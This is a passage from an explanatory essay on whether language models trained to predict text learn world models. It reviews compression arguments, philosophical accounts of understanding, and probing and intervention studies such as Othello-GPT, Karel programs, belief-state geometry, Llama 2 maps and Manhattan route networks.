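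Predicting only the next move takes less information than this. All three middle cells give the same fifty-fifty prediction, so the final activations, from which the network computes its probabilities, need to distinguish only three cases: at the left wall, at the right wall and at neither wall. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token. A transformer could therefore count the moves again at every step instead of passing the position from one step to the next. Teoh and colleagues cite a theorem that next-token training does not guarantee belief states in transformers.

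Their remedy is a second training task, in which a small additional network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that a transformer that performs both tasks perfectly must have belief states. Adding the task improved accuracy and planning in their experiments, which suggests ordinary training had missed some useful structure.

A defender of the argument can reply that recounting also gives the walker's position, or at least shows whether the walker is at a wall, when the prediction depends on it. No method gets down to 0.75 bits without separating the histories that end at a wall from those that don't. This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw. A network might calculate the position one way for short texts and another way for long ones, and fail on texts that resemble neither. Only experiments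 on the network itself can show how it calculates the position. Sutskever has also become more cautious about how far the learning carries over. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

### Rare facts

A fact that the text rarely mentions is hardly worth storing, like a page that occurs only once. For example, it takes only about 7 bits to specify a person's year of birth within a given century.

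Networks can store many facts if the text repeats them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. But most facts on the Web don't appear 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data. Kimi K3 is larger than that, but the K2 Team's largest model has little more than a third as many weights.

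In the corridor, compression can give a model far more incentive to track the position than to remember the colour of the walls. Suppose the walls may be red or green, and one report in 10,000 mentions their colour. Remembering the colour saves 1 bit per mention. Over the same 10,000 moves, tracking the position saves about 2,000 bits compared with the last-move rule.

This objection is correct, but it limits the conclusion rather than refuting it, because the argument supports only a partial model. We should therefore expect a network to represent frequently mentioned things in some detail, but to have a poor representation, or none, of a village mentioned on only two web pages.

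### Fiction and error

People also write novels, lies and mistakes, so text is an unreliable record of the world. Fiction is the smaller problem, because a dropped glass usually breaks in a novel too, and a character who has left the room doesn't answer questions there. The network has a reason to track the situation a text describes, whether or not that situation ever existed, because doing so saves bits.

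Errors in the text are a harder problem. True statements may be easier to compress than errors, because they agree with one another and errors don't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

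Krestnikov measured how each network divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50 percent. With random errors, a network with 86 million weights gave it 59 percent. Three smaller networks gave it less than 50 percent, at least partly because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in the text. When a consistent false rule produced the errors, every network gave the correct solution less than half of the probability (43.5 to 48.8 percent). The shares were closer to 50 percent when the solutions were equally long.

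The more common test checks how often a network gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. The 86-million-weight network did so 87 percent of the time. But that figure greatly overstates the effect, because the network divided the probability of a wrong answer among about a dozen possible errors. Each error would lose the comparison even if the network had no tendency to favor the truth.

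These results fit the idea that a consistent falsehood compresses about as well as a truth, but, as Krestnikov says, they don't show that compression is the cause. If it were, a false rule with many arbitrary constants should have done worse against the truth than a simpler one. The correct solution's share was 51.3 percent against a rule with 64 constants and 55.6 percent against a rule with one, so if anything the simpler falsehood did worse.

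The world shapes the text through writers, who often share the same mistakes. A popular myth is consistent and appears in many places, so learning it helps a network predict text as much as learning a fact does. Learning which kinds of writer repeat the myth also helps. Compression can give a network an accurate model of the world only as far as the text is accurate, or as far as the errors in it differ enough from one another for the truth to stand out.

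### Different worlds that produce the same text

Suppose a lift in a five-storey building moves one floor at a time, at random except at the top and bottom, and its operator reports "left" for down and "right" for up. These reports are statistically identical to the walker's, so a network could not learn from them whether they came from a corridor or a lift, however much it trained on them.

Both worlds have five places in a row and a forced turn at each end, and nothing else about them helps with prediction. A network can learn this shared structure, but learning what distinguishes the corridor from the lift would save no bits. A defender of world models can accept this, because a map of an underground railway also leaves out almost everything about the stations and still shows their order correctly. It remains open whether a structure that fits a corridor and a lift equally well is *about*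 either of them.

Ordinary text is much less ambiguous, because it describes the same things in many contexts. People walking along real corridors mention doors, carpets and tired feet, which lift operators have no reason to mention. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever pointed out that networks trained only on text can learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue. In his view, visual information slowly leaks into text, so what is hard to learn from a few billion words may become easier with trillions. The example shows that text carries a good deal of information about how colours relate to one another. One of the main disputes between the two sides is whether text could ever convey more than such relations.

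### Is compression understanding?

If a network does track the walker's position, some people would say that it understands the corridor at least a little, because they think understanding is a form of compression.

In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005) wrote, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains. There is always a program that just prints the facts, but it is as long as they are and explains nothing. Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, but that the equation will be extremely complex if the points are random.

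This gives a number for how well someone understands something, but the number depends heavily on which facts we count. By this standard, Chinchilla understood nothing about the Wikipedia text it compressed, because its weights take up far more space than the text. However, the same weights would also have helped compress any amount of other text.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) credits Daniel Wilkenfeld with bringing the information-theoretic notion of compression into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* starts with students who have crammed for a logic exam. One had memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. An experienced logician remembers only the main points and some general methods, and rebuilds the proof from them. On this account, one person understands a thing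 better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

Wilkenfeld accepts that not every compression improves understanding. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run saves space without making the proof any clearer. He answers that people would hardly ever store a proof that way, and that his account is about understanding in people. This answers the objection for humans, but it makes the account hard to apply to language models, which might well use such patterns to compress a proof.

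Queloz and Beckmann address this difficulty by comparing two ways of compressing Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of them into three laws. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by writing it in shorthand. Both compressions exploit real patterns. Kepler's laws capture patterns in how the planets move, so they can predict where Venus will be next month, whereas the shorthand relies on patterns in how Brahe wrote things down and only helps shorten other texts in the same notation.

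They conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding. They define understanding a domain as having a mental model of how its parts relate that makes the domain easier to predict. Whatever one can predict, one doesn't need to store separately, so understanding leads to compression. But a compressor can also exploit some other structure in the same data, so a short code doesn't show which structure made it short.

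The walker's reports are a numerical example of this. In an ordinary text file, "left" or "right" with a space takes 44 bits on average. Writing 0 or 1 instead cuts this to 1 bit and requires no knowledge of the corridor. Knowing the walker's position then saves only another quarter of a bit. Almost all of the compression therefore comes from shorter notation, like the stenographer's, and very little comes from knowledge of the world, like Kepler's.

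Queloz and Beckmann also reject a simple choice between modeling the world and modeling only words. A program can capture a shallow structure of language, such as which words often follow each other, or a much deeper one, such as English grammar, though both are still structures of language. They expect systems trained only for accurate prediction to arrive at what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. People prefer a few clear principles partly because they have to teach what they understand and show others that they understand it. Next-token training puts no such pressure on a network. If this is right, we should not expect a network's model of the corridor to look like the five numbered cells that a person would draw.

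People and models seem to organise what they know differently. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and rated how typical each item was. The researchers grouped the same items automatically, using the models' internal representations of the words. These groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

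The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In most models, the similarity between an item's representation and its category's representation correlated with the human ratings at below 0.2. BERT, an older and much smaller network trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.38. So the models trained to predict the next token captured typicality less well than a network trained on a different task.

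Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the items by adding two quantities: how many bits a group conveys about which item it contains, and how much the items in a group differ. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. The team concludes that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that is useful for flexible reasoning.

The finding about typicality is more convincing than this conclusion. The procedure that formed the models' groups makes the items in each group as similar as possible. Half of the score rewards that same similarity, so the models had an advantage from the start. The team also reports no correlation between the score and performance on a standard knowledge test, but its two coefficients, −0.20 and 0.51, have opposite signs. And the score measures how neatly a few hundred nouns fall into groups, not the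 code length of text. A network could group birds in a way no person would and still track perfectly which bird is in the cage.

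## Looking for a world model inside a network

Researchers cannot tell from a text's code length whether a network tracks the corridor walker's position or saves the same number of bits in some other way, so they record the network's activations and change them. Whether what they find counts as a world model depends on the definition, and some definitions are too broad to be useful here.

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the next state after each action. Every language model fits this definition, and so does a program that picks each word at random, because the text so far can be the state and adding a token can be the action. The definition therefore does not distinguish a network that tracks the glass from one that has only linked "let go of" with "fell".

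Three criteria, each a matter of degree, are a better test of whether a network has a world model. A feature of the world is readable if a simple function can recover it from the network's activations. The network uses the feature if changing it in the activations changes the output the way the same change in the world would. The network updates the feature correctly if the represented state changes along with the real one as events happen, including in sequences absent from the training text.

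The glass experiment described earlier would test the first two criteria. To meet the third, a network would also have to represent the glass as supported again if the woman catches it in the next sentence.

A network can meet one criterion without the others, or meet one only in part. In their 2025 paper on criteria, Li and colleagues accept approximate success as evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour, with cruder rules explaining the rest. They also speculate that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems, which work only for some kinds of text.

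### What a probe can and cannot show

A linear probe multiplies each number that a layer has computed for a token by its own weight and adds up the results. If the feature it is predicting has three possible values, the probe computes three such sums and picks the value with the largest sum. A researcher trains the probe's weights on examples with known answers, keeps the network's weights fixed, and tests the probe on new examples. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

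High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but it may be there for a trivial reason. Suppose a network trained on the walker's reports only stored a list of the moves. The list determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the position by counting the moves, even though the network never computed it.

Even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled version of its input, so researchers often train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare the results. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced another check, the control task. In a study of parts of speech, they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

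A network's input can contain more information than it seems to. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next. If n numbers describe the state, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are normally enough to reconstruct it. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. A network that merely passed on the last five readings would therefore appear to contain a model of the pendulum.

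A successful probe does not show that the information affects the network's output, because later layers may not use it. Testing this requires changing the network's activations and observing what it produces. In 2017, Alec Radford and co-workers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. When they fixed this unit at one value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at another it wrote unfavourable ones. The unit therefore influences the tone, although it does not determine the next character.

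### Othello-GPT

Othello is a good test because a list of moves does not directly show which colour of disc is on each square. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times without another move on its square.

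In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello transcripts that listed only the squares played, such as C4 or H6. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are full from the start. The transcripts did not mention colours or a board, or that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

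On new games, the network trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the one trained on championship games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

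The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent for the untrained network. The probe could not have worked out the board by itself from a scrambled list of moves, because it would then have done so for the untrained network too.

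To intervene, the team picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as a different colour. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers also used unedited information and partly undid the change. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations alone.

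The team repeated this with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06 errors. The network could not have stored what follows such boards, because no transcript could lead to one, so its predictions must come from something that works out legal moves from the state of the squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label of every disc switches after each move. This suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent at best for black, white and empty.

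A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. The discovery also made interventions simpler, because the weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square turns an opponent's disc into one's own. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's owner this way, and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

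The board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough by then, because any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. But changing the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the change, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

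In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found that all seven had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Many local rules instead of one

Probes and interventions do not show how the network works out the state of the board. In 2024, researchers traced parts of this calculation and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one unit responds when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of the board towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player.

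This rule is a rough guess, since discs on those squares do not guarantee a capture. When it is wrong, rules in later layers usually correct the result. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs other rules for the same situation elsewhere on the board. The researchers also listed the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal and found units in three of the layers that detect three quarters of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the whole calculation is a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that the network also uses a more general method.

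Some people take this as evidence against a world model. A few lines of code can state the rules of Othello for every square at once, and a person who had to learn separately what happens on each row would not seem to understand the game. The finding also weakens one form of the compression argument, which would lead us to expect the network to learn the short general rule. But training does not penalize the size of the model, and this network has about 25 million weights for a simple game, so it had little reason to avoid a long list of rules.

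The network's design also limits how it can track the board. A person following a game updates the previous board after every move. A transformer cannot do this over a whole game, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. It would need about as many layers as the game has moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Many rough rules applied in parallel may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

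The objection seems to confuse a world model, which is a representation of the state, with the local rules the network uses to compute it. Whichever rules it uses, the network produces one board that later layers use, even when that board is impossible. The rules do affect whether the network updates the board correctly. A general rule works on every square or on none, but one of a thousand local rules can be missing or wrong without much effect on the average error.

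Errors of this kind may be more common when the games differ from those in training. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) tested networks on random legal moves in Othello and chess. The networks had been trained on real games that people had played to win. The researchers looked for causal structure in the networks' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings in information from earlier tokens. When a network produced illegal moves, its attention also failed to capture such a structure.

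### A robot's position halfway through a program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a network that writes programs represents what the programs do. They used Karel, a teaching language for programs that make a robot move around a grid, turn, and pick up or put down markers. Each training text consisted of five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The texts never included the intermediate grids produced while the program was running.

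Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million weights on 500,000 such texts. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time. They recorded the network's activations after each instruction and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probe scores combine the accuracy for all three.

A probe could get these answers from a list of the instructions by learning what each one does. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed the meaning of the instructions. In one version, "turn left" meant turn right and vice versa. In another, all five instructions got new meanings; for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, the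 probes should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

| Meaning of the instructions | Linear probe | One-layer network as probe | Two-layer network as probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| All five changed | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

The scores fell in every case, so the activations contain more than the list, but it is hard to say how much more. The most powerful probe lost only 6 points when all the meanings changed, so it can evidently work out much of the answer itself. But a probe can convert the robot's true path into a mirrored one fairly easily, so the small drop in the second row probably understates what the network represents.

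Probes could also predict the robot's state two instructions ahead, before the network had written those instructions. The two-layer probe scored 77.3, while perfect knowledge of the current state, combined with the assumption that it wouldn't change, would score 75.6. The margin is small, but the same probe scored only 82.3 on the current state, so the current state alone probably doesn't explain the result. Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes what the probe has to predict but leaves the network's activations as they are, so it doesn't test whether the network uses the robot's position.

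### Belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. More often, a text leaves the state of the world uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is give each possible state a probability. After one "right", the corridor walker is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and after a second "right", in any of three. To update the probabilities after a token, an ideal observer considers each possible new state. It multiplies the probability of each old state by the chance that the old state would produce the token and lead to the new one, then adds up the results. Finally, it rescales the totals for all the new states to sum to 1.

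In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers represent these probabilities. Their first process has three hidden states and produces sequences of the letters A, B and C. The probabilities of the three states sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

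The team trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter and looked for a linear function mapping its 64 activations to points in the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and a function fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When the team shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the pattern collapsed into the centre, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

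This process cannot show whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token, because different beliefs lead to different predictions. The team therefore used another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who joins partway through has to work out where each group of three begins. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit.

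The network represented these states differently. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while differences in the next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. The team could read the belief states from all the layers together, but not from any single layer, including the last.

Theory does not guarantee that next-token training produces belief states in a transformer, but it did in this experiment. One reason is that a distinction that does not affect the next bit may affect a later one, and the network is trained to predict both. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. Their processes had at most five hidden states, and a realistic board game would have more belief states than a network could represent separately.

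### What shapes the map

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines which statistics of a sequence determine the form of the representation a network learns. In the study, a walker moves up, down, left or right at random on a two-dimensional grid but has to be at a given place after 20 steps. In one version, the walker must return to the start. In another, the walk ends at one of two places, and in a third, obstacles block some squares. The networks train on the first eight moves.

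Predicting the walker's whole future requires its position and the time, but predicting only its next move sometimes requires less. The researchers placed the obstacles so that on three different squares the walker can move only up or down, with the same probabilities on each. A network that represented only the information needed to predict the next move could treat these squares as one.

The trained transformers had only one or two layers, and all predicted as well as possible. Immediately after the first attention step, their activations clearly distinguished the three squares, and three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation: the walker's horizontal and vertical distances from the start, each divided by the number of moves, and the logarithm of the number of moves. This is a stronger result than an accurate probe, which shows that the position is somewhere in the activations,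 because it also shows that they contain little else.

The researchers also worked out how the network calculates the position. The attention step averages all the moves so far, giving each about the same weight. The network represents "left" and "right" as opposite directions, and likewise "up" and "down", so opposite moves cancel and the average gives the walker's displacement per move. This method correctly updates the position for every sequence of moves the network can receive.

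After attention, networks trained on different versions of the walk had almost the same representations. Their similarity was 0.95 to 0.97 in most comparisons, where 1 means the same geometry. Later in the network, the representations diverged as each took the form of the next-move probabilities for its own version. The statistics needed to predict the whole future therefore shaped the early representation, while those needed to predict the next move shaped the late one.

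Prediction alone does not explain this. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. These networks predicted just as well, and the researchers could read the position from their activations, but it was mixed with other information and had no separate stage. The transformer seems to keep the unneeded detail because its design makes it easy to average the moves. A clear internal map may therefore depend on the network's design as well as the task.

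### Places and dates in models of ordinary text

These experiments used artificial sequences whose hidden states the researchers knew exactly. For ordinary text, researchers must choose facts they can check. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used the names of places, people, artworks and news stories. They studied base versions of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, from a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

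They passed each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The table shows R² for the largest model on names the probes had not been trained on. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
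| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (date) | 28,389 | 0.75 |

Non-linear probes did hardly any better. The poor result for New York fits the compression argument, because most of the schools and bridges on the list rarely appear in text, so storing their locations would save few bits.

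A probe could produce such a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and put every town in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each town, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the town's true location than the town itself. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7 to 16 percent for the largest model, still far better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geography. They also found individual units that respond to location or date, and ran some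 basic interventions on them.

The main objection is that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of this kind. Li and colleagues therefore say that showing the map in Llama 2 is a learned world model would take more work.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turned this objection into a theory. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. The team proved that this regularity arranges the months in a circle in simple word-embedding models, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Larger language models have the same circle, and the theory also covers historical years and the locations of cities.

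*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of regularity. It predicts how a network trained on chord sequences arranges the chords internally, and relates the position of stars and planets on a sphere inside a language model to how their names co-occur.

Karkada and co-workers also removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle largely survived. They proved that this should happen if a hidden variable, here the time of year, controls the statistics. January and February both appear near "snow" and "frost", so the remaining text still places them close together. The circle therefore reflects the effect of the time of year on the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on any particular set of word pairs.

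So co-occurrence explains where the maps come from, but they could still be maps. Two cities appear together in text partly because they are close together on the ground, which is one way the world shapes text. The objection does refute the stronger claim that the model must have done sophisticated reasoning to arrive at its geography, since simple counting would have been enough.

These maps also differ from the board in Othello-GPT because they represent fixed facts. Paris stays where it is throughout a text, so the model has nothing to update. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas came closer to the example of the glass. They trained language models further on English descriptions of a series of actions in a simple setting, then gave them such descriptions and probed for the resulting situation. The probes did much better than chance but were far from perfect.

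### Intermediate steps in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, and used it to trace which units led to an answer.

The team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Units representing Texas were active on the way to this answer, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When the team replaced their activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. The team also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step calculation works alongside a simple association,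 much as Othello-GPT combines its representation of the board with simpler rules.

The method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment does not show how much of what they found came from predicting text.

### Which criterion each result meets

| Result | Readable | Used | Updated correctly |
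| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes, even on impossible boards | Almost always in random games, through many local rules |
| Robot in Karel programs | Partly; the probe may do some of the work | Not tested | Partly |
| Belief states | Yes | Not tested | Yes, in short sequences from very small processes |
| Position of the grid walker | Yes | Very likely, since later steps have little else to work with | Yes, for up to eight moves |
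| Places and dates in Llama 2 | Yes | Some evidence from single units | Does not apply to fixed facts |
| Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

Only Othello-GPT has passed direct tests of all three, and its world is just a board of 64 squares. For models trained on ordinary text, there is good evidence that they represent facts about the world, and in some cases they clearly use those facts. The evidence is weakest for correct updating, which a model would need to follow the glass from the woman's hand to the floor.

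## Where the learned models break down

A network can choose a legal next token almost every time and still have a badly wrong model of the world behind its training data, because very different situations often allow the same next token. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a long version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but it will suggest a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

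The corridor of five cells has the same problem on a small scale. The walker can go left or right from both the second and fourth cells, so a single predicted move can't show whether a network distinguishes them. Two predicted moves can, because the walker can go left twice from the fourth cell but only once from the second before reaching the wall.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has completely recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are right after every possible sequence. That guarantee doesn't extend to a network that is right 99.9 percent of the time, and real networks are at best nearly right. This leaves a gap in Sutskever's argument, because he infers from very good prediction that a network grasps what produces the text.

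### Two tests of coherence

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Both tests use whole continuations instead of single tokens, and count a continuation as possible for the network if the network gives each token in it a probability of at least 1 percent.

The first test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations can follow both, so the network fails if it allows a continuation after only one. The paper calls this test "sequence compression", but it is unrelated to code length. The second test uses sequences that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are possible from only one of them. Its two scores are precision, the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of the real distinctions that the network makes.

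### A street map of Manhattan

In the main experiment, the researchers generated routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on these written routes alone. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

The team used three sets of routes. The first contained only shortest routes. For the second, the team varied the street lengths at random to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes. The third contained random routes. The table gives the results in percent.

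| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state test | Different states: precision | Different states: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three networks did very well on the usual measures. They found valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of start and destination, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could nearly always read the current intersection from the activations. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the networks usually predicted different continuations, so they were not using the position consistently.

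The same-state test is strict. It counts as a failure if a network gives a turn a probability of 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other. The recall score is also a little unfair to the first two networks, because they should give a low probability to a legal turn that is never on a shortest route.

The team also has evidence that doesn't depend on these scores. They sampled 6,400 routes from the network trained on random routes and tried to reconstruct the map these routes implied. The reconstruction kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. The resulting map had streets labeled "northwest" that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few errors could explain this, the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those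 routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

### What detours did

The team then tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
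| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at every turn, roughly a third of them would include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, so a single detour was enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

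The impossible map and the collapse under detours come from different networks, though people often cite them together. The network with the impossible map still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when detours replaced half of its turns, and got clearly worse only when they replaced three quarters. So an incoherent map can still be good enough for a lot of driving. The fragile networks were those whose training routes never contained a wrong turn, so training did not reward learning how to recover from one. Othello-GPT shows the same split. The version trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as someone else chose some of the moves.

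Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models of the time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But it scored only 21 percent on the same-state test, which used pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements open. A Qwen model had the best score in the paper's table, 53 percent, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 40 percent.

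### Training for a more coherent map

Part of the problem was too little training. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, the network scored 65 percent on their version of the same-state test, and 85 percent of its routes were still valid when detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

Adding their second training task, predicting the next internal state, raised these figures to 71 and 95 percent. It also reduced the effective number of dimensions in which the activations varied from 160 to 53. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead gave the same 95 percent on detours but only 64 percent on the same-state test, so a network can recover from a detour without treating all routes to an intersection alike.

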